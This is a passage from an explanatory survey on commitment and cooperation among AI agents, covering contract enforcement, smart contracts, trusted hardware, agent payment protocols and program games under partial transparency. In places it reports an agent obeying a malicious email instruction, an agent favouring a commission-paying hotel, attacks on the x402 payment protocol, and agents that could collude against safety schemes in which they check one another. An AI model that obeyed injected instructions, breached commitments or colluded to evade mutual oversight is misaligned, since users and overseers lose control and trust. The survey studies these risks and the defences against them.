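Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem of observing actions by having players commit to sharing their rewards. Each player keeps a proportion *s* of whatever they earn and gives the rest to the other. In the example game, a player who defects against a cooperator ends up with 4*s* − (1 − *s*) = 5*s* − 1, because they also take on part of the other's loss. This is less than the 2 from cooperating if *s* is below 3/5. Against a defector, a cooperator ends up with 4 − 5*s*, which is more than the 0 from defecting if *s* is below 4/5. Both players will therefore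 cooperate, whatever the other does, if each gives away more than 40% of their earnings.

Under such a contract, the enforcer has to measure the players' rewards instead of watching their actions. Wages and profits are straightforward to measure, but in the example game, part of each player's payoff is enjoyment of a public good, which a court would find harder to measure than the contributions. Willis and colleagues, like the other authors, also assume a common currency that all players value equally.

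### Agents that learned to contract

Christoffersen and colleagues tested their model in 2023 with groups of two, four and eight agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from the rewards their actions bring. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained separately ended up with low payoffs, as did agents that could reward each other but could not commit to it beforehand. Agents that could sign contracts reached the highest possible total payoff at all three group sizes.

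One of the harder games was Cleanup, in which agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning brings no reward. The contract fixed a payment for each piece of waste removed. With more agents, standard training fell short here, probably because an agent could not judge a contract before it had learned how to behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts first, and then learn which ones to propose and accept. In most of the complex games, this did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents.

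The experiments only partly test the theory. The researchers wrote the form of each contract by hand, and the agents usually set only one number, such as the price per piece of waste. During the second stage of training, acceptance depended on a sample of only two agents besides the proposer, to make exploring different contracts easier. In a group of eight, this is much weaker than the unanimous consent the theorem requires.

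### Who may refuse and who may propose

Jackson and Wilkie's negative result depends on the missing signature, not on the number of proposers. Suppose only player 1 could make offers and player 2 had nothing to sign. Player 1 would collect the solo payoff of 3 and leave player 2 with almost nothing, for a total of 3. Mutual cooperation would be worse for player 1, who would have to pay player 2 at least 2 to prevent defection, leaving player 1 with at most 0. Without a signature, player 1 can't charge player 2 for the benefits of cooperating. The proposer in Christoffersen and colleagues' model can charge for those benefits, and so prefers the outcome with the highest total payoff.

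If both players must sign, letting both propose does no harm, at least in a game played once. In a procedure that Watson describes and Ellingsen and Paltseva studied, all players first make offers at the same time, and then each accepts at most one. A contract takes effect only if everyone it covers accepts it. Ellingsen and Paltseva's *Confining the Coase Theorem* finds that, with two players, every equilibrium meeting its consistency requirement is efficient, which reverses Jackson and Wilkie's two-player finding. The order of offers may also matter, since *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports more efficient equilibria when two players take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously.

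Christoffersen and colleagues' positive result depends on both who may propose and who may refuse. They prove that it holds if the same agent always proposes, but can fail if the right to propose can pass to another agent. Their example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 1 keeps the right to propose only as long as player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects in every round. Any other pair of actions gives the right to player 2 permanently. Since the proposer takes all the gains from a contract, player 1 would rather propose contracts that maintain this inefficient pattern than lose the right. Both players follow the contracts exactly, but their total payoff is still lower than it could be.

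The unanimity rule matters when there are more than two players. In the public-good game that Ivanov and colleagues used, each of the three players would gain most by staying out of an agreement between the other two. Under Christoffersen and colleagues' rule, a single refusal cancels the contract, so nobody contributes and the player who refused gets 0.

Dixit and Olson (1997) had already raised this problem with Coase's argument in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* They argue that bargaining is truly voluntary only if people first decide separately whether to take part, and then only those who have joined bargain. In their public-good model, the outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs upset the efficient one. Paltseva and Ellingsen likewise find that, with more than two players and voluntary participation,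 in some situations every consistent equilibrium is inefficient because people stay out to benefit from the others' agreement.

Players also have to learn of a refusal before they can respond to it. In Watson's model, players can make contracts only in pairs, and nobody sees what other pairs have signed. One example has two technology firms, each with its own supplier. If all four do their part, their payoffs add up to 16. Under the offer-and-accept procedure, a supplier can decline every contract and then choose the action that suits it best. The other supplier doesn't find out and carries on as planned, so the one that declined gets 9. Each supplier therefore needs at least 9, and each firm can secure 2 by refusing to sign. Together the four need at least 22, more than the 16 available.

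Watson proves that the players can still reach an efficient outcome if chains of contracts, formed over several rounds, connect them all. Early signers agree to pay a penalty if players further along their side of the chain fail to do their part. They can cancel later for a smaller penalty, so a refusal anywhere leads to a series of cancellations. The players then most likely fall back on an equilibrium of the base game, which leaves the one who refused worse off. News of a refusal takes time to spread, and some games with *n* players need at least *n* − 1 rounds of contracting.

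## Who carries out the commitment, and what if it is broken?

Watson's chains of contracts work because a court collects every penalty, and the other models also need something to carry out the players' commitments. In a program game, the shared computer does this, together with whatever makes the players act on its output. In a commitment-device game, the rule *R* turns devices directly into actions, so a spouse who has hired a flexible lawyer can't dismiss the lawyer halfway through the hearing. A mediator makes its clients' moves itself. In a contract model, a court or payment system moves money between players after they have acted.

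Contract models need the weakest guarantee, because the enforcer only has to be able to collect a player's money, and the payoffs already account for a player who defects and pays. In the other three models, a player who would rather defect must still cooperate, and the theory doesn't cover what happens if the player gets out of the commitment.

### Devices that fail by accident

Suppose both players in the example game submit the text-matching program. After the texts have matched, each player's device works with probability *q*, independently of the other's, and defects if it fails. With probability *q*², both devices work and each player gets 2. With probability *q*(1 − *q*), only player 1's device fails and player 1 gets 4. Player 2's device fails alone with the same probability, and player 1 then gets −1. If both fail, both get 0. Each player therefore expects

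2*q*² + 4*q*(1 − *q*) − *q*(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − *q*².

If both players submit the same program, each has an expected payoff of 1.89 when the devices work nine times in ten and 1.25 when they work half the time. A player who submits a different program gets at most 0, because the opponent's device defects whether it works or not. Cooperation therefore survives for any probability *q* above 0 that a device works.

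If one computer runs both programs and they always fail together, each player expects 2*q*. This is slightly less than if the programs failed independently, because the players still get a total of 3 when only one program fails, but nothing when both fail.

Failures to punish are more serious. Suppose the devices always cooperate when they should, but a device that should punish cooperates by mistake with probability 1 − *q*. A player whose own program reliably defects then expects 4(1 − *q*). This is more than 2 if *q* is below ½, so punishment has to work at least half the time.

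### Players who break the commitment on purpose

Now suppose the devices never fail, but player 1 can override their own device after the texts have matched. With probability *p*, an enforcer notices in time, makes player 1 cooperate after all and charges a fine *F*. Player 1 then gets 2 − *F*. Otherwise player 1 gets 4. Overriding doesn't pay if

*p*(2 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)4 ≤ 2, which means *F* ≥ 2(1 − *p*)/*p*.

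If the enforcer arrives too late to change the action, the defection stands and the fine must be at least 2/*p*. This is 2 more than the minimum fine when the enforcer arrives in time, whatever the value of *p*.

| Chance of detection | Smallest fine if the enforcer also restores cooperation | Smallest fine if the defection stands |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.22 | 2.22 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 18 | 20 |

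These fines also deter a player who expects the other to override, because defecting against a defector gains only 1.

Deliberate breach is a bigger threat to cooperation than accidental failure. An accident is equally likely whatever the player wants, so it doesn't make one program more attractive than another. A player overrides a device exactly when doing so raises their payoff. Players whose devices fail half the time still expect 1.25 each. If the devices work perfectly but the players can override them unseen, no fine is large enough to deter them, so both override and get 0.

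Deterrence is harder in practice because players can't pay more than they have. If an enforcer can collect at most 2, it must detect at least half of all breaches, even if it can also restore cooperation. The enforcer may also be unable to tell an override from an accident, and then has to fine the player for either. If an honest player's device fails one time in ten, and the enforcer detects one failure in ten and charges 18, that player expects to pay 0.18 per game despite doing nothing wrong.

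### Promises without an enforcer

Some players punish themselves with a bad conscience. This works like a fine with a detection probability *p* of 1, because players always know when they have broken a promise.

A laboratory study, *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, compared binding and non-binding offers of money to settle a costly conflict. In theory, a binding offer should lead to a settlement that strongly favours the proposer, while a non-binding offer should achieve nothing because the recipient can take the money and fight anyway. Without binding offers, proposers should therefore offer nothing, and conflict should always follow.

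Binding offers reduced conflict in the laboratory, although 30% of responders rejected them and the offers were more equal than predicted. Avoided conflicts accounted for 87% of the gain. Non-binding offers also helped, but less, and only 39% of their gain came from avoided conflicts. The other 61% came from people spending less on the conflicts they did have. The participants were people, so the results are weak evidence of how much restraint to expect from software.

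Purely selfish players can also cooperate if someone controls the order in which they act. Salcedo (2012), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, develops an example by Nishihara in which two arrested suspects share a lawyer. The lawyer schedules their meetings with the prosecutor in random order, advises each to stay silent unless the other has already confessed, and tells them nothing else.

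In the example game, a player advised to cooperate doesn't know whether they are moving first or second. If they defect, half the time they are first, so the other player learns of it and defects too, and the first player gets 0. The other half of the time, the other player has already cooperated, and the defector gets 4. The average is 2, the same as for cooperating, so the player has just enough reason to cooperate. Salcedo's general condition is that the gain from defecting alone must be no greater than the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and here both are 2. If a lone defector got 4.1, the players would no longer cooperate. Nobody has to enforce the punishment, because a player who learns that the other has defected wants to defect anyway. But the lawyer has to control when the players act and see each action before the next, and the players must be unable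 to take their actions back.

### Cancelling a commitment by agreement

An enforcer who can collect a fine may agree not to. Suppose player 1 promises to pay an outsider 2.5 if player 1 defects, and player 2 relies on this and commits to cooperating. Player 1 and the outsider can then secretly cancel the deal, because player 1 gains 2 by defecting and can give the outsider 0.5 of it. If player 1 owes the 2.5 to player 2 instead, the contract is safe, because player 2 would lose 3 from the defection and would want at least that much to cancel, which is more than player 1 would gain.

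Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, study how far a contract with a third party can commit a player when the two can renegotiate it. In one of their games, player 1 makes an offer that is worth either 1 or 3 to player 2. Player 1 would make the better offer if they expected player 2 to refuse the worse one, but player 2 loses 1 by refusing it. A contract with a third party can make refusing worthwhile. But if both parties to the contract see the worse offer and can freely rewrite their terms, they will, because together they are better off if player 2 accepts. Player 1 foresees this and makes the worse offer.

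The threat can survive if the third party can't see which offer player 1 made. When player 2 proposes new terms, the third party can't tell whether the change is justified, so it refuses. In another example, the third party is equally uninformed, but the contract has no effect on the outcome. Commitments to outsiders are therefore fragile unless something prevents the two sides of the contract from rewriting it.

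### Operators who change the agent

So far, each player has been a single decision-maker, but an AI agent also has an operator, the company or person that runs it, who can replace its model, instructions or code. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) notes that methods based on reading source code have difficulty when someone can change the code after inspection.

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses for this problem that businesses can put into their own contracts. It is a May 2026 working draft by two reporters for the European Law Institute, which has not yet adopted it. Each party promises that it is using a system the contract allows and that its settings match the agreed ones. If a party uses a different system, the draft lets the contract treat that party's actions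 as outside the contract, treat the party as in breach, or require it to accept the consequences of those actions and compensate the other side.

Compensation for the full loss would be 3 in the example game. Because the defection is not undone, this deters the operator only if the victim can prove the swap at least two-thirds of the time. A secret change of model or prompt would be hard to prove that often, because the victim sees the agent's behaviour but not what produced it.

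Reputation is even weaker if the operator can start again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes reputation among its proposed safeguards but notes that it depends on persistent identity, since agents could otherwise return under a new one. An operator who can do that faces almost no reputational penalty for breaking a commitment.

An agent may also depart from its instructions against the operator's wishes, by making a mistake or following a malicious instruction in an email. A fine gives the operator a reason to make such accidents rarer, but it does not necessarily influence the agent. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) argue that even if the law could hold an agent responsible, legal obligations alone would not give it a reason to care about breaking them. They conclude that agreements with agents need enforcement that prevents breaches.

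### Smart contracts and escrow

A smart contract is a program that automatically carries out the terms of an agreement. It runs on a blockchain, a record kept jointly by many computers. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes one agent hiring another to do a computation. The first deposits the payment in the smart contract, the second submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money. This escrow matters for agents because nobody can sue them.

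A smart contract can guarantee payments but not conduct outside the blockchain. In the example game, each player could deposit 2 and get it back only by contributing. If the contributions are payments on the blockchain, the contract can record them and even collect them in advance. If contributing means cleaning a river, somebody has to report who did it, and the players must trust that person as they would trust a court.

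Unlike payments between the players, deposits can also support cooperation when an enforcer can count the contributions but not tell who made them. A smart contract can destroy both deposits if fewer than two units arrive. With deposits of 2, a lone defector gets 4 − 2 = 2 and gains nothing by defecting, while the player who contributed ends up with −3. After a defection, both players would like to cancel the rule and recover their deposits, so the threat is credible only if nobody can rewrite the code.

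### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor designed to stop anyone, even the machine's owner, from reading or altering the code and data inside it. It can give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which code it is running. Schlegel and Sun report that running language models this way on Nvidia's Hopper chips reduces performance by no more than 7%. Attackers have found ways around the protection, for example by observing the timing of memory operations. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes a blockchain registry, part of the ERC-8004 standard, that can keep a shared record of checks on which code is running.

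In the example game, the hardware would stop an operator from swapping the program after the texts had matched, but it would not make the operator act on the output. To do that, the hardware would also have to control the unit, for instance by holding the only key to a digital wallet.

Ciliberto and colleagues combine the two kinds of control. Their agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through tools that the Airlock controls. With each tool request, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract, whatever the outcome. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is wrong. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the agent, which nobody has to trust, does the difficult work.

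In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights away and obtain a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the hotel is rated 5, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the fraud. When the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, the Airlock pays the agency €300 from escrow. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

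Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold for any agent, including a malicious one. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the tools' descriptions of the world. A hotel may cancel a confirmed room, and a contract may require a flight and a hotel without requiring that their dates match. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested how well agents can find the proofs, or at what cost.

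The Airlock can block an action, but it can't make an agent act. In the example game, an agent defects by keeping its unit, which breaks no rule. When the deadline passes, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the deposit. To guarantee cooperation, the Airlock would have to hold both units from the start, which would make it a mediator.

### Payment protocols for agents

Several companies have published protocols that let agents pay for things. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address the problem that existing payment systems are designed for a human to click "buy". The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes signed digital permissions called mandates. A user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100 signs an "open" mandate containing that condition. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a "closed" mandate for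 that purchase. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the purchase meets the user's conditions. These checks must run in ordinary deterministic code, because the designers treat the agent as a potential attacker.

AP2 therefore limits what an agent can spend, much as an Airlock would. It constrains the merchant less. The merchant signs the shopping cart to signal that it will deliver the goods, but if it doesn't, the mandates and receipts serve only as evidence. The specification leaves dispute resolution to others and doesn't yet cover one shopping agent passing its authority to another. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, the user's signature may come from a key held by a trusted agent provider rather than by the user. In that case, the merchant has to rely on the provider to report the user's wishes accurately.

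In agent payment protocols, every party can follow the rules and the user can still pay for something other than what they authorised, because no single participant checks the whole chain from permission to delivery. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled AP2 and three other protocols in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* and used a theorem prover to search for sequences of events that break the intended guarantees. Their 86 test cases reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and revealed 40 new inconsistencies.

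One of the four is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025 and which reportedly handled more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. A website answers a request with a price, and the agent sends the request again with a signed payment. An intermediary checks the signature and the balance, and the site may then prepare the service before the payment settles on the blockchain. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) traces a class of flaws to this gap between checking a payment and settling it.

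*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) measured the effects with more than 25,000 test payments and confirmed some problems on live services. In the worst configuration, buyers received the service despite a failed payment in about 5% of requests, even with an honest intermediary. Random failures at that rate would hardly matter, but a buyer who learns how to cause them can deliberately breach the commitment whenever it is profitable.

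### Contract law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has legal force only where a state enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it or because its terms are written in computer code. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's actions are attributed to the person who used it, even if the result was unexpected. A party cannot excuse a breach merely because an automated system caused it.

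As an exception, an optional article bars a party from relying on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. This protects an operator whose agent makes an obvious mistake. It also gives operators a reason to pass off a deliberate breach as a malfunction, though the knowledge requirement limits how often this will work.

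The model law leaves many questions to other law, including who must pay for damage and what claims a user has against the company that supplied the system. It also adds no new means of enforcement. A court can order compensation after a breach, as in the right-hand column of the table of fines, but the victim must first find and prove the breach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends arbitration and cancellation periods for valuable agreements, but notes that they work only at human speed.

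American law already goes partway in the same direction. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, whose rules for "electronic agents" suggest that purchases by AI agents can be valid. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that in California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously.

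In a 2026 paper, the American Arbitration Association argues that existing contract and agency law is ill-equipped for autonomous agents, according to Forkast's *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*. The European Commission seems to see a need for at least standard terms. Its *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* describes an expert group that began work in July 2026 and will help the Commission write model contract terms for AI contracting.

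Much of the remaining uncertainty is about evidence and who bears the loss. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper had authorised. On 2 December, members of the US House of Representatives asked witnesses who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority. The payments company FIS told them to look to the existing payment rules, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026).

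## What if commitments or actions cannot be seen clearly?

A bank that knows what a shopping agent spent, but not what the shopper authorised, can see the action but not the commitment behind it. The four models depend to different degrees on seeing commitments and seeing actions. Before play, the players or their devices need to know what the others have committed to. After play, someone may need to know what the players did.

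| Model | What must be visible before play | What must be visible after play |
|---|---|---|
| Program game | The full text of each program, to the other program | Nothing, if the outputs bind the players |
| Commitment-device game | The type of each device, to the other device, but not a neutral player's action | Nothing, if the rule *R* binds the players |
| Mediated game | The mediator's rule, to the players, and who has delegated, to the mediator | Nothing, if the mediator controls its clients' moves |
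| Contract model | The terms, to the players | The actions, or something that reveals them, to the enforcer |

Only contract models need a record of actions, because in the other three the actions follow automatically from the commitments. If commitments might not be carried out, someone has to watch the actions in those models too. Before play, a mediator has the easiest task because it only needs to know who has delegated to it. Programs and devices have to predict what another program or device will do, and the prediction can be wrong.

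### Misreading a program

Suppose both players in the example game submit an honest program, which cooperates with any program that looks honest and defects against the rest. It wrongly rejects another honest program with probability *f*. It wrongly accepts a disguised defector with probability *e*, where a disguised defector is a program made to look honest that always defects. Each program reads the other separately, so their errors are independent.

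For two honest players, a wrong rejection has the same effect as an accidental device failure, because the program defects. Each player's expected payoff is therefore the same as for failing devices, 3*q* − *q*² with *q* = 1 − *f*, which simplifies to (1 − *f*)(2 + *f*).

A disguised defector gets 4 if the other program accepts it and 0 otherwise, so it expects 4*e*. Cooperation holds if

4*e* ≤ (1 − *f*)(2 + *f*).

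| Chance of rejecting an honest program (*f*) | Honest player's expected payoff | Highest tolerable chance of accepting a disguised defector (*e*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 50% |
| 10% | 1.89 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.25 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.29 | 7% |

Programs can therefore read each other quite badly and still cooperate, provided they accept honest programs sufficiently more often than disguised defectors. Dividing both sides by 4(1 − *f*) shows that a disguised defector's chance of acceptance must be at most (2 + *f*)/4 of an honest program's. This fraction is one half when programs never reject an honest opponent, and rises towards three quarters as they reject honest opponents more often.

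If the reading carries no information, a program accepts disguised defectors as often as honest programs, so *e* = 1 − *f*. The condition then becomes 4 ≤ 2 + *f*, which is impossible because *f* is a probability. The only exception is when programs reject everyone and nobody cooperates.

The calculation also shows what a program should do when it cannot read its opponent at all. Suppose this happens half the time. If the program cooperates in those cases, it accepts half of all disguised defectors and never rejects an honest program. Cooperation is then just sustainable, and each player gets 2. If the program defects in those cases, it never accepts a disguised defector, but honest players expect only 1.25 each.

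Even a perfect disguise does no harm if using it lowers the defector's payoff enough. A defector who always passes, but whose disguise lowers the payoff by 2, ends up with 4 − 2 = 2 and gains nothing. Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, describes a related argument by the economist Robert Frank, who thinks evolution favoured physical traits that reliably signal a person's disposition. The evidence includes the psychologist Paul Ekman's finding that people struggle to lie without giving themselves away through involuntary facial expressions.

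### Misreading an action

A court can make the same two mistakes about actions. Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone the court finds to have defected pays the other *K*. The court identifies a defector with probability *d* and wrongly finds against a cooperator with probability *w*.

If both players cooperate, each is as likely to receive a mistaken payment as to make one, so each still expects 2. A lone defector expects 4 − *dK* + *wK*. Cooperation therefore holds if

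*K* ≥ 2/(*d* − *w*).

If the court catches 90% of defectors and wrongly blames 10% of cooperators, a payment of 2.5 is enough. If it catches 50% of defectors and wrongly blames 40% of cooperators, the payment must be at least 20. If it blames defectors and cooperators equally often, no payment is enough.

Contracts can therefore compensate for poor visibility in a way that programs cannot. In the example game, a program's harshest punishment for a defector is to defect as well, which leaves the defector with 0. If disguised defectors get through too often, the program has no harsher punishment to deter them. A contract can raise *K* until even a small difference between *d* and *w* deters defection, as long as the players can afford to pay.

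### Changes that leave no trace

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of partial visibility. Instead of receiving its opponent's text, as in Tennenholtz's model, a program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A *transparency map* determines which belief each submitted program produces. If the belief always identifies the opponent's program with certainty, the result is an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

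Most cases lie between these extremes, and the important question is whether a player can change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program the player might submit, every belief that program might receive and every action in the base game, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action when it receives that belief.

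They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the base game. The theorem covers two-player games and equilibria in which neither player randomises. In the example game, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

For the proof, suppose two programs lead to mutual cooperation. Player 1 can replace their program with one that produces the same belief but defects. Player 2's program responds only to the belief, which has not changed, so it still cooperates. Player 1 now gets 4 instead of 2, so the original programs were not in equilibrium. The same kind of substitution rules out every outcome in which a player would rather have acted differently. Conversely, the players can reproduce any equilibrium of the base game by submitting constant programs.

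Duclaux and colleagues compare the theorem to a principle that the economist Bengt Holmström established for employment-style contracts in 1979. An additional signal can improve such a contract if and only if it provides information about the agent's action beyond what the outcome provides. For example, the court that blames defectors and cooperators equally often provides no such information.

Players may need to see very little about each other's rules to cooperate, but they have to see the right thing. Being able to detect some deviations isn't always enough. In one of Wärneryd's examples, players see only which of two classes the other's rule belongs to. Class A contains the rules that cooperate with members of class A, and class B contains the rules that defect against them. Two players who cooperate with class A and defect against class B each get 2. If one of them switches to a rule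 that defects against class A, that rule belongs to class B, so the other player defects. The players don't have to recognise copies of their own rule, only whether the other's rule cooperates with class A. Wärneryd proves that, with suitable classes, the players of any finite two-player game can get arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs.

Players cannot have a full view of each other's rules if they may use any rule at all. Wärneryd supposes there is a complete list of rules, each specifying a response to every rule on the list. One can then write a new rule that responds to each listed rule with a different action from the one that rule takes against itself. The new rule differs from every listed rule in at least one response, so the list was incomplete. Program games avoid this problem by allowing only rules that a computer can carry out, and Kalai and colleagues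 do so by limiting the commitment devices players can use.

Critch and colleagues mention related research by Joseph Halpern and others on "translucent" players, who are partly transparent to each other. This research finds that more cooperation is possible, but it assumes common knowledge that the players are rational, even in situations that never arise. Critch and colleagues think this assumption may be unrealistic for present-day systems and institutions.

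### Cooperating with similar programs

Programs may be able to cooperate even if each receives only a single number measuring how similar the other is to itself. Duclaux and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Oesterheld and others in which each program chooses its action, possibly at random, based on that number. If a player switches from a cooperative program to a defecting one, the two programs become less similar, and the other program can respond.

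The example game shows the trade-off this creates. Suppose each program measures its difference from the other, and the measurement includes an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each program cooperates if the result is at most *T*, which is between 0 and 1. Two copies of the same program have no difference, so each accepts the other with probability *T*, and each player expects *T*(3 − *T*). A defector whose program differs by *δ* gets through with probability *T* − *δ*. Cooperation therefore holds if

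*δ* ≥ *T*(1 + *T*)/4.

If *T* is 1, copies always accept each other and each player gets 2, but a player whose program differs by less than 0.5 still gains by defecting. If *T* is 0.5, the programs deter any defector whose program differs by at least 0.19, but honest players get only 1.25 on average.

The measure also has to reflect behaviour, because a program that always cooperates and one that always defects may differ in their text by a single word.

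### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Duclaux and colleagues tested their model in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the example game, except that a lone defector gets 3 instead of 4. The players chose among eight programs, including ones that always cooperate, ones that always defect and ones that search for a proof of cooperation. Given a belief about its opponent, a program added up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it knew who they were. It cooperated if the total reached a threshold, called its caution. The researchers measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the transparency map removed.

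Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. At a caution of 0.5, cooperation required transparency of only 0.14 if the beliefs reflected how similarly programs behaved and 0.07 if they reflected how similar the code was. At a caution of 1, programs cooperated only when certain, and cooperation required full transparency.

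The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population cooperated fully at or above the threshold, and none did below it. With full transparency, all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and 97.5% still did after the researchers added two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one particular proof-searching program.

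The exact thresholds depend on the payoffs, the choice of programs and the answer to an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite assumption about those proofs, cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but without a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always allows more equilibria, because a more informative map also changes the programs' inputs and so may change how they act.

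Their main concern is that AI agents might cooperate when people don't want them to. Some safety methods rely on agents checking or challenging one another, and cooperation there means collusion. Designers might therefore want to limit what such agents can learn about each other.

### Does noise destroy the advantage of moving first?

In the misreading calculation, small errors do little harm. Economists studying a different kind of commitment, in which one player moves first and the other responds, came close to the opposite conclusion. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) uses a game that resembles a market with two firms. The leader chooses a large or a moderate quantity, and the follower chooses a small or a moderate one. The leader's payoff is listed first.

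| | Follower chooses small | Follower chooses moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses large | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses moderate | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by choosing small if the leader chooses large, and moderate if the leader chooses moderate. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader chooses large and gets 4.80. If they choose simultaneously, moderate is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both choose moderate and the leader gets 3.20.

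Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees removes the leader's advantage. Suppose the follower is sure that the leader will choose large. The follower then treats any signal of moderate as a mistake and still chooses small. But that lets the leader switch to moderate and get 6.40. The leader therefore can't be certain to choose large in equilibrium, even if the signal is wrong only one time in a million. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to choose moderate.

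Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on excluding random choices. Let *ε* be the probability that the signal is wrong. Huck and Müller's game has another equilibrium, in which the leader chooses large with probability 1 − *ε*. A signal of "moderate" is then equally likely to be right or wrong, which makes the follower indifferent between its two quantities. After that signal, the follower chooses small with probability (1 − 4*ε*)/(2 − 4*ε*), which makes the leader indifferent too.

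The leader expects a payoff of about 4.78 in this equilibrium if the signal is wrong 1% of the time, and 4.60 if it is wrong 10% of the time, both far above 3.20. But the equilibrium exists only if the signal is right at least three times in four, so a commitment can still fail if the signal is too inaccurate.

Huck and Müller had students play the game for five rounds, with a new opponent each time and 20 leaders at each noise level. With 1% noise, 13 leaders chose large in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. These results support van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium over Bagwell's. Without noise, the number went from 15 to 14, apparently because some students became bored with such a simple game and tried something else.

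Theoretical work on learning is more favourable to Bagwell. Schlag and Oechssler (2000) analysed the noisy game with many models of learning and evolution, almost all of which could end in the equilibrium without a first-mover advantage. Often it was the only possible result. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that, barring special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the noiseless game survives small amounts of noise. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, identified an exception in which the leader has to buy an essential input from a supplier who sets its price. Random choices then no longer restore the outcome that perfect observation would produce.

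The follower may also be able to see the leader's choice perfectly, but only at a cost. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost makes commitment worthless in many standard games, because equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could see nothing. A follower who is already sure of the leader's choice has no reason to pay to check it, so the leader could change that choice unnoticed. Commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also found an equilibrium that preserves commitment's full value when the second mover can choose how precise a signal to buy.

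Honest programs in the example game avoid Bagwell's problem because when a program rejects its opponent, it defects, which its owner would prefer anyway. In Huck and Müller's game, a follower who responds to a mistaken signal loses 1.60.

The effort of checking an opponent is a bigger problem for programs. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. If searching for a proof lowers a player's payoff at all, a player facing FairBot does better by submitting the program that always cooperates, which doesn't search. Two FairBots are therefore no longer in equilibrium, and if one player switches, the other gains by defecting. The text-matching program avoids this, because a program that skips the check no longer matches. PrudentBot avoids it by defecting against programs that always cooperate.

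### Secret instructions

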